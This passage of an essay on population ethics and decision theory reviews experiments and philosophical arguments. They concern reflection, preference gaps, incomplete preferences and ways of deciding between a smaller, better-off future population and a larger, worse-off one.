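Like many people, Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. His own theory forbids this combination. According to his sure-thing principle, tickets 12 to 100 should not affect either choice, because they pay the same in Gambles 1 and 2, and the same in Gambles 3 and 4. Without those tickets, the two choices are identical. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that Savage convinced himself he had made an error and decided he preferred Gamble 3 after all.

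In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tried the same thing on people who, unlike Savage, had no theory to defend. They gave participants a version of Allais's problem, showed each of them an argument for the pattern of choices they had not made, and asked them to choose again. Afterwards, the most common pattern was still to break the principle. For decades, many economists took this as a sign that such choices express what people really want.

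Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, got a different result by changing the procedure. They began by asking 110 people, mostly students, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. One of the six rules was transitivity, which requires someone who chooses A over B and B over C to choose A over C. Participants endorsed a rule by letting the experimenters use it to choose for them, with real money at stake. About 85 per cent endorsed each rule. Only about 10 per cent endorsed the opposite rules, so participants weren't simply agreeing to whatever they were offered.

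The same people then chose between lotteries that Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked because they tend to lead people to break the rules. People who had endorsed a rule broke it just as often as people who hadn't. Whenever someone broke a rule she had endorsed, she saw the rule and her choices side by side and could change either, both or neither.

| What people did about a conflict | Share of conflicts |
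|---|---|
| Changed the lottery choice to fit the rule | 47% |
| Gave up the rule and kept the choice | 13% |
| Left the conflict as it was | 37% |
| Something else | 3% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck treat the 47 per cent as mistakes by the participants' own standards, since people chose to revise when they had more information. These revisions are the best evidence of endorsement in any of these experiments. Oddly, though, reflection left more than a third of conflicts unresolved, and nobody checked later whether the revised choices had lasted.

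A difference in procedure may partly explain why so many more people revised than in 1974. Slovic and Tversky's participants read somebody else's argument against what they had just done, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck's saw a rule that they had already endorsed themselves. It is easier to dismiss a stranger's argument than your own earlier decision. But Slovic and Tversky also studied only one, contested principle, while the 47 per cent is an average over six, including one that hardly anyone would defend breaking, that you should take a lottery that gives you a better chance of every prize. So we can't attribute the whole difference to the procedure, but if even some of it is due to procedure, then how people are led to reflect affects what they conclude.

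People may also not have thought much before changing their choices. In a shorter online version, those who changed their choices to fit the rule did so very quickly, and people with lower scores on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to make the change. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that the speed could reflect a strong preference. It could also reflect deference to a rule on a screen. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes their method, and the more direct confrontations that other researchers use, as a sort of "education" or "preaching".

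Revising choices until they are consistent also doesn't show that a person has a preference. Suppose someone prefers A+ (future A with everyone two points better off) to A, but cannot rank either against another future, B. If an experimenter makes her choose anyway, she may take A over B in one round and B over A+ in another. These choices and her preference for A+ over A form a cycle, which violates transitivity. When she sees the conflict, she can make her choices consistent by taking A+ over B instead, even though she still has no preference between the two.

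The method would still suit questions about population. Participants could first say whether they accept the two general principles in Parfit's mere addition paradox, then rank A against B. Researchers would learn what people give up when the principles imply that B is better, and whether that depends on the order in which they saw the principles.

### Judgments about philosophical cases

A lottery participant can check her choices against a rule, but in philosophy people often have only their reaction to an imaginary case. Philosophers disagree about whether more reflection would improve that reaction. Some dismiss surveys of the public because they think respondents answer without reflecting. Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021), in *On Second Thought*, tested whether reflection changes people's answers.

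In one case that Kneer and colleagues used, Wanda reads the correct time from a station clock that has been broken for days and happens to be right at that moment. Most philosophers say Wanda doesn't know the time, while other people are divided. The researchers tried four ways of making participants think harder: a forced wait of 40 seconds with instructions to read carefully, double pay for the "right" answer, a warning that they would have to give detailed reasons, and a math puzzle to solve beforehand. A fifth group answered without any of these.

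None of this made a detectable difference among the 179 participants. Slower answers were no different from faster ones, and people who said they enjoyed analytical thinking answered much like everyone else. In a follow-up with 264 people, those promised double pay did answer differently from those who had simply answered, but their answers were further from the philosophers' view. In the first experiment, the double-pay group's answers had seemed slightly closer to that view, and Kneer and colleagues suspect the discrepancy is due to chance. In a third experiment, 385 people judged whether a nervous student who gives the right date in an exam knows it, or believes it. Again, the four methods had no detectable effect.

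These experiments could easily have missed a small effect. *Reflective Reasoning & Philosophy*, a review of the wider evidence, finds reliable links between reflection and philosophical judgment among both philosophers and laypeople, though the role of reflection may depend partly on other factors. The two findings are compatible, since people who habitually reflect may hold different views from people who don't, even if an extra 40 seconds of reflection doesn't change what either group thinks.

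If Wanda's case is typical, reflection fails the first of the four tests. The public was divided to begin with and stayed divided after thinking harder, which weakens any support this result might give to the idea that people have settled views.

The reflection was also very limited. Kneer and colleagues call it "thin", meaning that people paid more attention and made more effort. They contrast it with the kind the philosopher Antti Kauppinen has in mind, in which someone talks the case through with you, varies the examples and draws out what your answer implies. A person who cannot rank A and B is more likely to need the second kind. Looking at "10 billion" and "30 billion" for another 40 seconds will not show her that her view of quality conflicts with her view about adding happy people. A good interlocutor would point this out in a few minutes, but would also be choosing which conflict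 to point out.

### Speaking for the people of 2050

A group of Japanese researchers runs "Future Design" meetings, where people spend hours reflecting on the future together. Some or all of the participants play an "imaginary future generation" and argue on its behalf.

In early 2017 they held three such meetings in Yahaba, a commuter town of about 27,000 people in northern Japan. They wrote to 1,000 residents chosen at random and took the first 26 who accepted. These residents split into four groups to discuss public housing or public facilities in 2050. At the first meeting they spoke as themselves. At the second they imagined that they had travelled to 2050 at their present age, and wore *happi* festival coats as a reminder that they now represented the people living then. At the third they could take either point of view, but had to give reasons for their proposals and offer advice to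 the next generation.

Several answers changed. On a five-point scale, agreement that Yahaba would probably be a comfortable place to live in 2050 rose from 3.72 after the first meeting to 4.00 and then 4.22. Agreement that people today are responsible for the problems under discussion rose from 3.25 after the second meeting to 4.00 after the third. The groups' discussions also moved from the buildings themselves to the quality of life of the people using them, and then to the community as a whole.

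It is hard to know what caused these changes. Every group followed the same order, and there was no comparison group that met three times without playing the role of people in the future. Seven hours of discussing their town may have been enough to make residents feel more responsible for it. Only 20 of the 26 participants answered the last questionnaire, and those who kept coming were probably the most interested. The statistical evidence for several of the changes was marginal.

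The groups didn't converge on a plan either. Of the two that worked on public housing, one proposed housing with childcare where people of different ages would mix, and the other proposed low-maintenance housing for vulnerable people and elderly people living alone. These plans don't contradict each other, but the two groups finished the same exercise with different priorities.

After the third meeting, residents who said they had thought from the standpoint of future people also tended to say they had thought from the standpoint of people living now. Fourteen of the 20 rated both the same. The researchers take this as a sign that one person can hold both standpoints at once, and call this a shared viewpoint. That may be right, but someone who ticks "agree" beside most statements would produce the same pattern.

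Hara, Ikenaga and colleagues (2025), in *Policy design and decision criteria for sustainable water supply*, describe a more recent series of five meetings with 15 employees of the water bureau in Suita, a city near Osaka. The employees first drew up a vision of the city's water supply in 2050 and a list of measures to take. After reviewing a policy decision from 30 years earlier, they repeated both tasks while imagining they were living in 2050. Their visions and proposed measures were very different the second time, mainly because they judged by different criteria. They proposed measures out of a sense of crisis about the future, and paid more attention to how households use water. Once again, everyone took the present-day perspective first. Bureau staff led the discussions, which may have made it awkward for participants to show no interest in the future of the water supply.

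There is better evidence that the role itself can affect decisions. Hara and colleagues report that in a controlled laboratory experiment in 2017, groups with an imaginary future generation were more likely to take later generations into account, even when it cost them money. Interviews after other meetings suggested that the effects last for some time. The interviewers also found that people who had played the future generation felt intellectually superior. This is a kind of endorsement of their new views, but people who feel superior for having changed their minds are not the best judges of whether the change was an improvement.

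The meetings concern a place the participants know, only a few decades from now, so they can safely assume that its residents will want things like running water. Using the same exercise for A and B raises a deeper problem. Whatever Yahaba decides about its housing, somebody will live there in 2050, and a resident in a festival coat can speak for them. But almost nobody who would exist in A would also exist in B. A participant who spoke for the people of A would presumably want A, because otherwise they would never be born, and one who spoke for the people of B would want B for the same reason. If each world sent one delegate per billion inhabitants, B would win by 30 votes to 10. That would be fair only if population size should decide the matter, and the participants were trying to find out whether it should.

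### Making the future vivid

Role-playing may work partly because it makes a vague future easier to picture. In Nautilus, the cognitive scientist Jim Davies describes an experiment by the psychologist Sangil "Arthur" Lee and his colleagues, who recorded brain activity while people imagined things that varied in how concrete and pleasant they were. They used the recordings to build a measure of how vividly someone is imagining something, then applied it to people choosing between earlier and later rewards. The further away a reward was, the less vividly people seemed to imagine it.

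Davies connects this with behavioural studies suggesting that we care less about what we can't clearly imagine. For example, people tend to say they would rather have depression than diabetes, although depression is generally much worse. We can picture a patient on dialysis, and the image is disturbing, but depression has no such clear image. He concludes that we should try to imagine the future more vividly, with help from novels and films.

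Lee's measurements link distance with faint images, but they don't show that deliberately forming a sharper image changes what someone chooses. They also concern rewards for the person choosing, and no one choosing today will be alive to receive a reward in the year 3000.

If it did work, it could correct a bias against the future as a whole. A person who ignores distant generations only because she can't picture them may decide, once she can, that they matter more than she thought, and she would probably see this as an improvement. Davies thinks that, on reflection, how hard something is to imagine should not affect its value.

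How vivid imagining should affect the choice between A and B is much less clear. Davies mentions *Star Trek*, with its hopeful future, and *Ready Player One*, in which people spend most of their waking hours in virtual reality. Either could make a future with 30 billion people easier to picture, but they would leave very different impressions of it. A fair experiment would have to depict both futures equally vividly and show lives equally typical of each. Even then, pictures convey the quality of a life better than the number of people, so vivid imagining could strengthen the tendency to treat both futures as simply "billions of people" and lean towards A.

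### Revealing a preference or instilling one

The researchers behind the Japanese meetings want people to develop "futurability", which means becoming happier by giving something up for the sake of future generations. Hara and colleagues write both of "activating" futurability, which suggests that people already had it, and of "generating" it, which suggests that they didn't. They don't need to choose between these words, because where the motive came from matters little when the aim is to get a city's water pipes replaced, though it matters a good deal to someone who wants to know what she prefers.

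Most people in Yahaba presumably cared about the town's children before the exercise, but ordinary meetings about housing give them little occasion to say so. If the role only directed their attention to that concern, it was closer to revealing a preference than to creating one. But the organisers also told them to advocate the interests of the people of 2050. People who argue for a position often talk themselves into it, and we expect some of that happened whether or not the position suited them.

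A better comparison would have some groups speak for the residents of a neighbouring town that competes with Yahaba for money. If those participants became just as devoted to that town, and stayed so, the exercise would seem to instil loyalty to whomever people are told to represent. If only the concern for 2050 outlasted the meetings, it would be more likely that participants already had that concern before they took part.

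Researchers could use the same idea for A and B by assigning half the participants to argue for each future and questioning everyone again a month after the roles end. If the advocates of A mostly kept their new view while the advocates of B returned to their original views, that would suggest people already leaned towards A. If both groups kept the views they had argued for, the roles probably created those views.

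Participants would also need a way to say that they still had no preference, which the money experiments didn't give them. In Kessler and colleagues' games, a person who entered no answer earned nothing for herself or the stranger. Nielsen and Rehbeck acknowledge that their design cannot identify indifference. Someone who thought hard, reached no ranking and pressed a button because she had to would look the same in the data as someone who had made up her mind.

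## Indifference and preference gaps that survive reflection

Suppose a woman has read the arguments about population size, discussed them with people on both sides, and taken a month to think. She still has no preference between future A (10 billion people at welfare level 60) and future B (30 billion at level 30). The question is no longer new to her, so she must be either indifferent or unable to rank the two. Philosophers use the small-improvement argument, which spells out the reasoning behind the sweetening test, to show that she isn't indifferent. It relies on A+, which is A with everyone at level 62:

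1. She prefers neither A nor B.
2. She prefers A+ to A.
3. She does not prefer A+ to B.
4. If she judged A and B exactly equal, she would prefer A+ to B, because she prefers A+ to A.
5. So she does not judge A and B equal, and has a preference gap.

Premise 2 is safe to assume for most people. Someone might think welfare above level 60 adds nothing worth caring about, but an interviewer can find that out by asking her.

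Premise 4 is less secure because people don't notice every difference. Suppose a person scores futures by adding average welfare to 0.102 times total welfare in billions. A then scores 121.2, B 121.8 and A+ about 125.2. Suppose also that she forms a preference only when two scores differ by more than 3.8. She then prefers A+ to A, but has no preference between B and either of them. She seems to have a preference gap, but she has a single way of scoring futures and just doesn't notice small differences. A bigger improvement would show this. If everyone in A were at level 64, A would score about 129.3, and she would prefer it to B. When a person like her has no preference between two futures, improving one by more than twice the smallest difference she can notice must make her prefer it. If it doesn't, she probably has a real gap.

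### Unsure or vague

Premise 1 would be false if she preferred one of the two futures without knowing which. Premise 3 would be false only if her hidden ranking put A+ above B. Suppose she knows that she ranks futures by average welfare plus some share of total welfare, but doesn't know the share. She thinks it lies between 1/12 (about 0.083) and 1/8 (0.125), with every value equally likely. She prefers B to A if the share is above 0.1, and B to A+ if it is above about 0.114. So by her own estimate, there is a 60 per cent chance that she prefers B to A and a 26 per cent chance that she prefers B to A+. If an interviewer asks about either pair, she will honestly say that she can't tell.

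This reply is more convincing when the question is which future is better, since that might have an answer nobody has found. A preference belongs to a person, so if her share is 0.11 and not 0.09, something about her has to make that true. It could be a disposition she hasn't noticed, but that becomes harder to believe after a month in which nothing has revealed it. She could also use the average value of her unknown share, about 0.104. She would then put B slightly ahead of A (123.75 to 122.5) and A+ ahead of B (126.6 to 123.75). A person who is merely unsure can therefore act on her best guess, and the small improvement would change her choice.

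Her share may instead have no exact value, just as there is no exact height at which a person becomes tall. The philosopher John Broome argued in 1997 that much of what looks like incomparability is vagueness of this kind. If he is right, it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that she prefers B to A, whereas if she has a gap, it is false. Few respondents could say which describes them, and it is hard to think of a survey question that would settle it.

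Neither reply supports the view that she is indifferent. To be exactly indifferent between A and B, she would need a share of exactly 0.1, which is very unlikely if she has a hidden share and not definitely true if her share is vague. The small-improvement argument is therefore a better argument against indifference than for a preference gap.

### On a par

The philosopher Ruth Chang accepts that neither of two such options is better and that they aren't equal, but denies that they are incomparable. In 2002 she proposed that they may be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Her main example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, and her argument also applies to A and B.

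A version of A in which everyone is at level 5 is clearly worse than B, so the two are comparable. A series of tiny increases in everyone's welfare would bring that version up to level 60. Chang thinks that a tiny change in one respect can't make two comparable things incomparable. If so, A at level 60 is still comparable with B. Neither is better, and the small-improvement argument has ruled out their being equal, so they must compare in some other way.

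One objection is that a similar argument leads to a plainly false conclusion. If a tiny improvement to A never takes us from "B is better" to "B isn't better", then B remains better than A however good life in A becomes. So at least some arguments by tiny steps fail. A defender of parity has to explain why comparability can't end at some step, or fade gradually, as A's being worse than B does.

Someone who finds A and B on a par has compared them and reached a view, which the word "gap" leaves out. Someone who has never been able to compare them has no view but would give the same answers about A, A+ and B, so the sweetening test can't distinguish these two people. Chang later used parity to explain how someone might settle a hard choice by commitment, an act of will by which she gives herself a reason for one option.

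### Several utility functions at once

Economists represent a complete ranking with a utility function, which gives every option a number, higher for preferred options. They can represent a ranking with gaps using a set of utility functions, U. A person weakly prefers x to y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U, and that preference is strict if u(x) > u(y) for at least one u. She is indifferent if every function gives x and y equal numbers, and she has a gap if one function gives x a higher number and another gives y a higher number.

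Suppose she cares about total and average welfare but has no view about how to trade them off:

| | Total welfare (billions) | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 60 |
| A+ | 620 | 62 |
| B | 900 | 30 |

Total and average welfare both rank A+ above A, so she prefers A+ to A. Total welfare ranks B above both A and A+, while average welfare ranks B below both, so she has a preference gap between B and each of them. This is the pattern the small-improvement argument requires, and it is neither confused nor contradictory.

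*Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2022) traces models of incomplete preferences to work by the mathematician Robert Aumann in 1962, the economist Truman Bewley, and Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok in 2004. Aumann found the assumption of completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint" (quoted in Cettolin and Riedl, 2015, *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*). He showed that a single utility function can respect all of a person's strict preferences even if she has gaps, but it will also rank pairs that she doesn't. For example, adding a tenth of the total to the average correctly ranks A+ above A, but it also ranks A+ above B, a preference she doesn't have.

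We can represent preference gaps by using a set of utility functions instead of one. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved that such a set exists for any preferences over lotteries that satisfy the standard conditions of expected utility theory apart from completeness. A person weakly prefers one lottery to another when the first has at least as high an expected utility on every function in her set.

The set also determines how wide her gap is. If we keep B fixed and vary the welfare level of the 10 billion people in A, different people will start and stop having a preference at different levels:

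| How she values futures | Prefers B when A's level is | Has no preference when A's level is | Prefers A when A's level is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average plus exactly a tenth of the total | Below 60 | Exactly 60 (indifference) | Above 60 |
| Average plus a share of the total, anywhere from a twelfth to an eighth | Below about 57.3 | About 57.3 to 63.3 | Above about 63.3 |
| Average and total, with no view on the trade-off | 30 or below | Between 30 and 90 | 90 or above |

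The person in the last row would have no preference even if everyone in A were at level 85, because A would still have less total welfare than B. Few people who say they can't rank A and B would go that far. Most of them probably have some idea of a reasonable trade-off, which puts them nearer the middle row.

The different functions in the model could be separate values that she holds, different ways of making a vague weight precise, or guesses about a ranking that she has but can't identify. The model therefore fits the vagueness and uncertainty replies as well as it fits a real gap. It also gives the gap sharp boundaries. Nobody's preferences change at exactly level 57.3, so a realistic gap would itself have vague boundaries.

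The model also does not predict what she will choose. If she may choose anything that no other option beats, she could take B over A+ today and A over B tomorrow, ending up with A when she could have had A+. This sort of pattern is what a money pump exploits, through a series of acceptable trades that leaves a person worse off.

### What choices can reveal

Savage suggested a version of the sweetening test in 1954. A bonus of any size on either option should sway a person who is indifferent, but if she strictly prefers one option, a small enough bonus on the other won't change her choice. Danan's *Revealed preference and indifferent selection* (2006) turned this into a theorem by separating what a person chooses from what she likes. It assumes that she never chooses something she likes strictly less, that her likings don't jump when options change very slightly, and that for any option there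 is a very similar one she would like more. Under these assumptions, her choices reveal her likings completely, and she is indifferent between two options when the slightest improvement to either one makes her choose it.

Suppose someone always chooses the future with more total welfare, and breaks ties in favour of fewer people. One future has 10 billion people at welfare level 90, and another has 30 billion at level 30. Both total 900 billion units, so she chooses the smaller population. But if the 30 billion were even slightly better off, she would switch. By Danan's theorem, she is indifferent between the original two futures.

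Danan's theorem assumes that people have no preference gaps, and Savage's test can give the wrong result for someone who has one. If she has to choose between A and B, she might take A out of habit and keep taking it when B gets slightly better. Savage's test would then wrongly classify her as strictly preferring A. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, notes that whatever an undecided person picks when forced to choose, a person with complete preferences could have picked too. His solution is to let people postpone the choice.

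Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, tested for preference gaps using choices about money. Over two sessions, participants chose between a sure gain and a lottery with two equally likely prizes. They could earn a small bonus by committing to an option immediately, or give up the bonus and wait until the second session. Danan and Ziegelmeyer treated giving up the bonus to postpone the choice as a sign of a preference gap, and concluded that preferences were "significantly incomplete". Their measure of indecision was about the same for safer and riskier lotteries.

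Cettolin and Riedl object that this conclusion depends on a link between having a preference gap and wanting to keep one's options open. Someone with a complete ranking might also wait in order to learn more.

### Letting chance decide

Cettolin and Riedl used a design without postponement. Participants chose one of two urns and won €15 if a ball drawn from it was their chosen colour. Each urn held 100 balls, each red or black. Participants knew urn A's mixture, which went from all red to all black in steps of five balls over 21 choices. They did not know urn B's mixture, which stayed the same. For each choice, they could instead say they were indifferent, and a fair random device then chose the urn.

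Someone who thinks Urn B has 40 balls of her colour should choose "indifferent" only when Urn A also has 40. If she can say only that Urn B has between 30 and 50, she may be unable to rank the urns when Urn A has 35, 40 or 45. Cettolin and Riedl therefore took choosing "indifferent" more than once as the sign of a preference gap. About half of the participants did so.

They also ran a control experiment that replaced the unknown urn with a safe payment. Hardly anyone used the "indifferent" option more than once, so people in the main experiment probably weren't careless or unable to notice small differences. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), the published version of the research, still finds that about half of people behave as if they have gaps.

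This is good evidence of gaps in belief. Everyone wanted the €15 but didn't know which urn was more likely to provide it. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) distinguishes this "indecisiveness in beliefs" from "indecisiveness in tastes", which the model with several utility functions describes. A person who can't rank A and B is indecisive in tastes, because both outcomes are stipulated and she has nothing to guess. The urn results are more relevant to people who don't know whether a carbon tax would help people in the year 3000.

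The signs of a gap almost disappeared in the control experiment, which comes closer to testing tastes. This seems to conflict with Danan and Ziegelmeyer's finding of gaps in the same kind of choice, between a safe payment and a lottery. Perhaps some of their participants postponed their choice for reasons other than a gap. Or perhaps people with gaps would rather decide later than let a coin decide for them, in which case the control experiment missed them.

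People may also like to randomise for reasons other than a preference gap. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) list indifference and hedging as well as incomplete preferences. They designed a procedure to identify choices that no broad class of complete preferences would allow, and found that flexible models of complete preferences often couldn't explain what people did. But in *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney attributes most of the wish to mix options to randomness in how people choose, and only a small proportion of cases to incomplete preferences. So asking for a coin toss is weak evidence that a person has a preference gap.

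### Fifty menus of gift cards

Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, tried to identify indifference and preference gaps in the same people. The options were six pairs of gift cards, each pair worth £20, for places such as supermarkets, coffee shops and a bookshop near the University of St Andrews. Participants saw 50 menus of two, three or four pairs and could choose as many pairs as they liked from each. At the end they received one pair from a randomly selected menu, plus up to £2.40.

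If a participant had picked every pair on that menu, a random draw decided which one she got. If she had picked only some, she could choose one of those and keep the full £2.40, or switch to a pair she had rejected and get only £1.20. One group of 138 people had to pick something from every menu. Another group of 135 could instead say "I'm not choosing now". If that menu came up, they lost 30p and had to choose then.

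In one of the models that Gerasimou tested, a person picks something only if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu. When two options are both on the menu, she always picks both or neither if she is indifferent between them, and never picks either if she can't compare them. Under this model, someone with a preference gap between future B and both versions of future A would pick A+ from a menu of A and A+, but would put off choosing from any menu that included B.

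Participants who could defer did so on 7.4 per cent of all menus and on 12 per cent of menus with only two pairs of cards. About half of these participants (69 people) deferred at least once. On the two-pair menus, the group that couldn't defer picked a single pair 84 per cent of the time and both pairs 16 per cent. In the group that could, these figures were 75 and 14 per cent. If the groups were otherwise alike, most of the deferrals replaced what would have looked like definite preferences. But the groups took part on different dates, so the comparison is weaker than one with random assignment.

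Laziness alone does not explain why people deferred, since they had to go to the bottom of the list to do it and took longer when the menu was longer. They were also more consistent when they did choose: 14 of the 69 people who deferred were perfectly consistent, compared with three of the 66 who never deferred. Some of this difference was inevitable, because people who skip difficult menus have fewer chances to contradict themselves. *Choice, deferral, and consistency (2022)* reports a similar result from an earlier experiment, in which incomplete preferences explained most deferring participants' behaviour better than ordinary utility maximisation.

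Gerasimou then looked for the model that best fitted each person's 50 decisions. In the group that could defer, ordinary utility maximisation best fitted 30 people, and models with incomplete preferences best fitted 44. The other 61 didn't fit any of the models well. Of the 37 people who best fitted the model described above, 30 seemed to be indifferent between some options and unable to compare others, even though they were only choosing among gift cards.

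These gaps didn't always last. Of the 74 people whose choices fitted some model well, 17 chose like people with gaps in the first half of the experiment and like ordinary utility maximisers in the second. Another eight changed in the opposite direction. Gerasimou suggests that some people may have learned their preferences during the experiment, although nobody told them anything new about the gift cards. If people can close a gap within an hour of choosing between gift cards, we shouldn't assume that somebody's first failure to rank A and B is permanent.

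### Looking for the same signs in the year 3000

Researchers cannot bring about A or B to match a participant's choice. They could offer to donate to organisations that work towards one kind of future or the other, but this would bring back the problem with the urns, because participants would have to guess what each organisation would achieve. Hypothetical questions with stipulated outcomes test preferences better, even if people have less reason to answer them carefully.

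Feldman and Zhou (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice*, planned an experiment in which participants go through lists of choices involving lotteries and may defer some of them. This lets the researchers measure the range over which each person is unsure. A similar list for the far future could keep B fixed and raise the level of the 10 billion people in A from 50 to 70, one point at a time. Participants could choose A, choose B, call the two exactly equal, or say that they can't rank them.

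Someone who adds exactly a tenth of the total to the average should be undecided only at level 60. Someone whose share ranges from a twelfth to an eighth should be undecided at all six levels from 58 to 63. The steps between levels have to be small, because with steps of five points the second person would be undecided only at 60 and would look indifferent. How many levels a person is undecided at is better evidence than the label she picks, because many people use "equal" to mean "I can't decide".

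The list would need a control like Cettolin and Riedl's safe payment. Researchers could ask the same participants to compare 30 billion people at welfare level 30 with 30 billion at levels from 20 to 40. Only welfare varies, so participants don't have to weigh it against population size. If a participant is undecided at six levels here too, she probably doesn't notice small differences in welfare, and her answers about A and B aren't good evidence of a gap.

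Finally, researchers would need to repeat the list after participants had spent time on the arguments, and again some weeks later. Deferral should become less common, even among people whose gaps remain, because someone who has finished thinking about A and B doesn't hope to learn anything by waiting and so has no reason to pay for another month. The best evidence of a gap that survives reflection would be a person who no longer wants more time but is still undecided over the same range of levels.

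## The view that a person without a preference should just decide

A woman who has thought hard about future A (10 billion people at welfare level 60) and future B (30 billion at level 30) may not want more time to think and still be unable to rank them. Many people would tell her to just decide. That advice could mean at least four different things, and an objection to one may not apply to the others.

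### Four ways of deciding

A person with no preference between two futures could simply take one. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this picking in 1977, and thought it was common in supermarkets. As Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing*, they said that people choose when a difference in their preferences determines what they take, and pick when there is no such difference. A shopper who wants one of two identical cans of soup has no preference between them, so she picks. According to Stone (2011), in *The Concept of Picking*, she then relies on some cause unrelated to reasons. For example, she may take the can nearer to her hand.

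The shopper is indifferent between the cans. A woman with a preference gap between A and B can also pick one, but the two futures differ in ways she cares about.

In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit later turned to decisions at the other end of the scale, those that will transform a person's beliefs and values and that she can't take back. The person knows this when she decides, and she keeps thinking about the option she turned down, perhaps as a standard for judging how her life has gone. Edward VIII may have opted when he gave up the throne for the woman he loved, and so may a gifted teenager who has to choose between becoming a concert pianist and becoming a mathematician. People facing such decisions can't just ask which option best satisfies their desires, as they usually would, because each option would give them different desires and they can't tell beforehand what those would be like.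 Oxford University Press (2021) notes that this anticipates L. A. Paul's work on "transformative choices", such as whether to become a parent.

Ruth Chang's idea of commitment applies to options that are on a par, which she regards as comparable but not equal. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, argues that parity, rather than ignorance or incomparability, makes such choices hard. Walden (2024), in *The Poets of Our Lives*, describes Chang's account of how a person can choose between them. The facts provide "given" reasons for each option, but these don't determine which to choose. The person can then put her will behind some feature of one option, which creates a new "will-based" reason for it. Walden's example is Hortense, a tuba student in the twenty-fourth century whose boyfriend is about to leave for three years on a planet with no tuba players. Committing herself to the relationship gives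 her a new reason to go with him.

The most ambitious way to decide is to create one's own values. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who was torn between joining the Free French forces and looking after his ailing mother. Sartre told him, "You are free, therefore, to choose—that is to say, invent." As Walden reads Sartre, the student's choice is meant to differ from a coin toss because, by choosing, he endorses one option in light of the values of the person he becomes through that choice.

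Joe Carlsmith defends a similar view, which he calls "active" ethics. A passive person always tries to match some standard outside her present choice, even if that standard is only what she would want if she knew more. Carlsmith imagines someone who tries to do whatever she would do with full information, and who then gets full information. Following her rule now means doing whatever she does, so it can't help her choose. One of Carlsmith's friends was distressed that his ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* books. Carlsmith answers that the friend is free to reject that self.

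Each way of deciding would commit the woman to something different:

| Way of deciding | What she does about A and B | What follows for other futures |
|---|---|---|
| Picking | Takes A | Nothing |
| Opting | Joins a movement devoted to A, knowing that it will change her | Whatever she comes to value there |
| Commitment | Puts her will behind the quality of life in A | A reason to favour quality, of uncertain strength |
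| Making her own values | Decides how much total welfare counts compared with the average | A ranking of all futures by population and welfare |

For example, she could decide to score each future by adding 0.09 times its total welfare, in billions, to its average welfare. A would then score 114 and B 111. If everyone in B were one level better off, B would score 114.7 and win, and she would have to accept that or change the weight. If she had picked A without adopting a rule, she would be free to pick again.

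### The argument for deciding

The case for just deciding goes roughly like this:

1. She can't avoid affecting which future comes about, because doing nothing also favours one of them.
2. No further fact would settle which one she should prefer.
3. If no fact would settle it, neither decision is a mistake.
4. So she may decide either way.

This shows only that she may decide. Anyone who says she should just decide also has to explain what is wrong with going on without a preference.

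The first premise is plausible for humanity as a whole. Ullmann-Margalit calls it "drifting" when someone makes a big decision through a series of small ones without noticing that it is big. She quotes the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who say that people can get locked into a career or a marriage this way without ever having made a definite decision. The population of the year 3000 will probably be determined in much the same way, by billions of couples deciding whether to have another child.

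The first premise is much less convincing when applied to one person. If she does nothing, she may well make A or B slightly more likely, but she has no idea which. She can also do a lot for the far future without ranking the two, since both require that humanity doesn't die out first. If there were a referendum on population policy, she could abstain. A government that has to write the policy can't abstain as easily, so the premise is most convincing for people whose actions will predictably make one of the futures more likely.

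### Too many ideal selves

The second premise is false if one future is better than the other, whatever anyone thinks about it. The woman could then decide on the wrong one, even if nobody ever found out. People who tell her to just decide usually don't believe in facts of this kind. But many of them think that what she should want depends on what she would want under ideal conditions, so there could still be an answer for her to look for.

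The philosopher Horne argues that better information will often give a person too many desires. It removes some, as when a thirsty man learns that his drink is poisoned, but it also adds others. Someone who has never heard of kiwi fruit might love it if she tried it, so by the same reasoning she has some reason to try it. She would also love many other things if she tried them, too many to fit into one life.

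Horne's main example is Greenie, who wants health, friends and an interesting life, and has a very strong desire to protect the environment. If she had full information and reasoned perfectly, she might become a conservationist, a marine biologist or an investment banker specialising in green technology. She might also become an eco-terrorist who finds the work meaningful and gets on well with the other eco-terrorists. These are all ideal versions of Greenie, and some of them would disgust each other.

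Choosing the ideal self most like the actual Greenie seems natural but may not give a single answer, since several may be equally like her. It also isn't clear whether to measure likeness by the number or the strength of the present desires an ideal self keeps. Horne also asks why likeness should matter. We idealise people because they are often mistaken about what they want, so it is odd to give special weight to the desires they started with.

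The woman who can't rank A and B could instead let ideal versions of herself vote. There might be 100 of them, voting on three futures: A, B, and A+, which is A with everyone at level 62. Sixty rank B first, then A+, then A. The other 40 rank A+ first, then A, then B. In a Borda count, a voter's first choice gets two points and her second gets one, so A+ wins with 140 points to B's 120. If we take A off the ballot, B beats A+ by 60 to 40, although every voter ranked A below A+ and nobody has changed her ranking.

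Horne is fairly confident that a better voting procedure could solve technical problems like this one. The more serious objection is that hardly anyone could work out how their ideal selves would vote, and even someone who could might not care about the result. The selves who voted for the winning option might have done so for reasons that contradict each other.

Horne therefore proposes that the actual person chooses which ideal self to trust, much as voters choose a representative who then uses her own judgment. This seems to hand the decision back to the confused person whom idealisation was supposed to improve. Horne replies that all the candidates are already fully informed and consistent, so it is up to the person which of them she follows. People already do something like this when they choose a role model, or turn down a job because they don't want to become the kind of person who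 would succeed in it.

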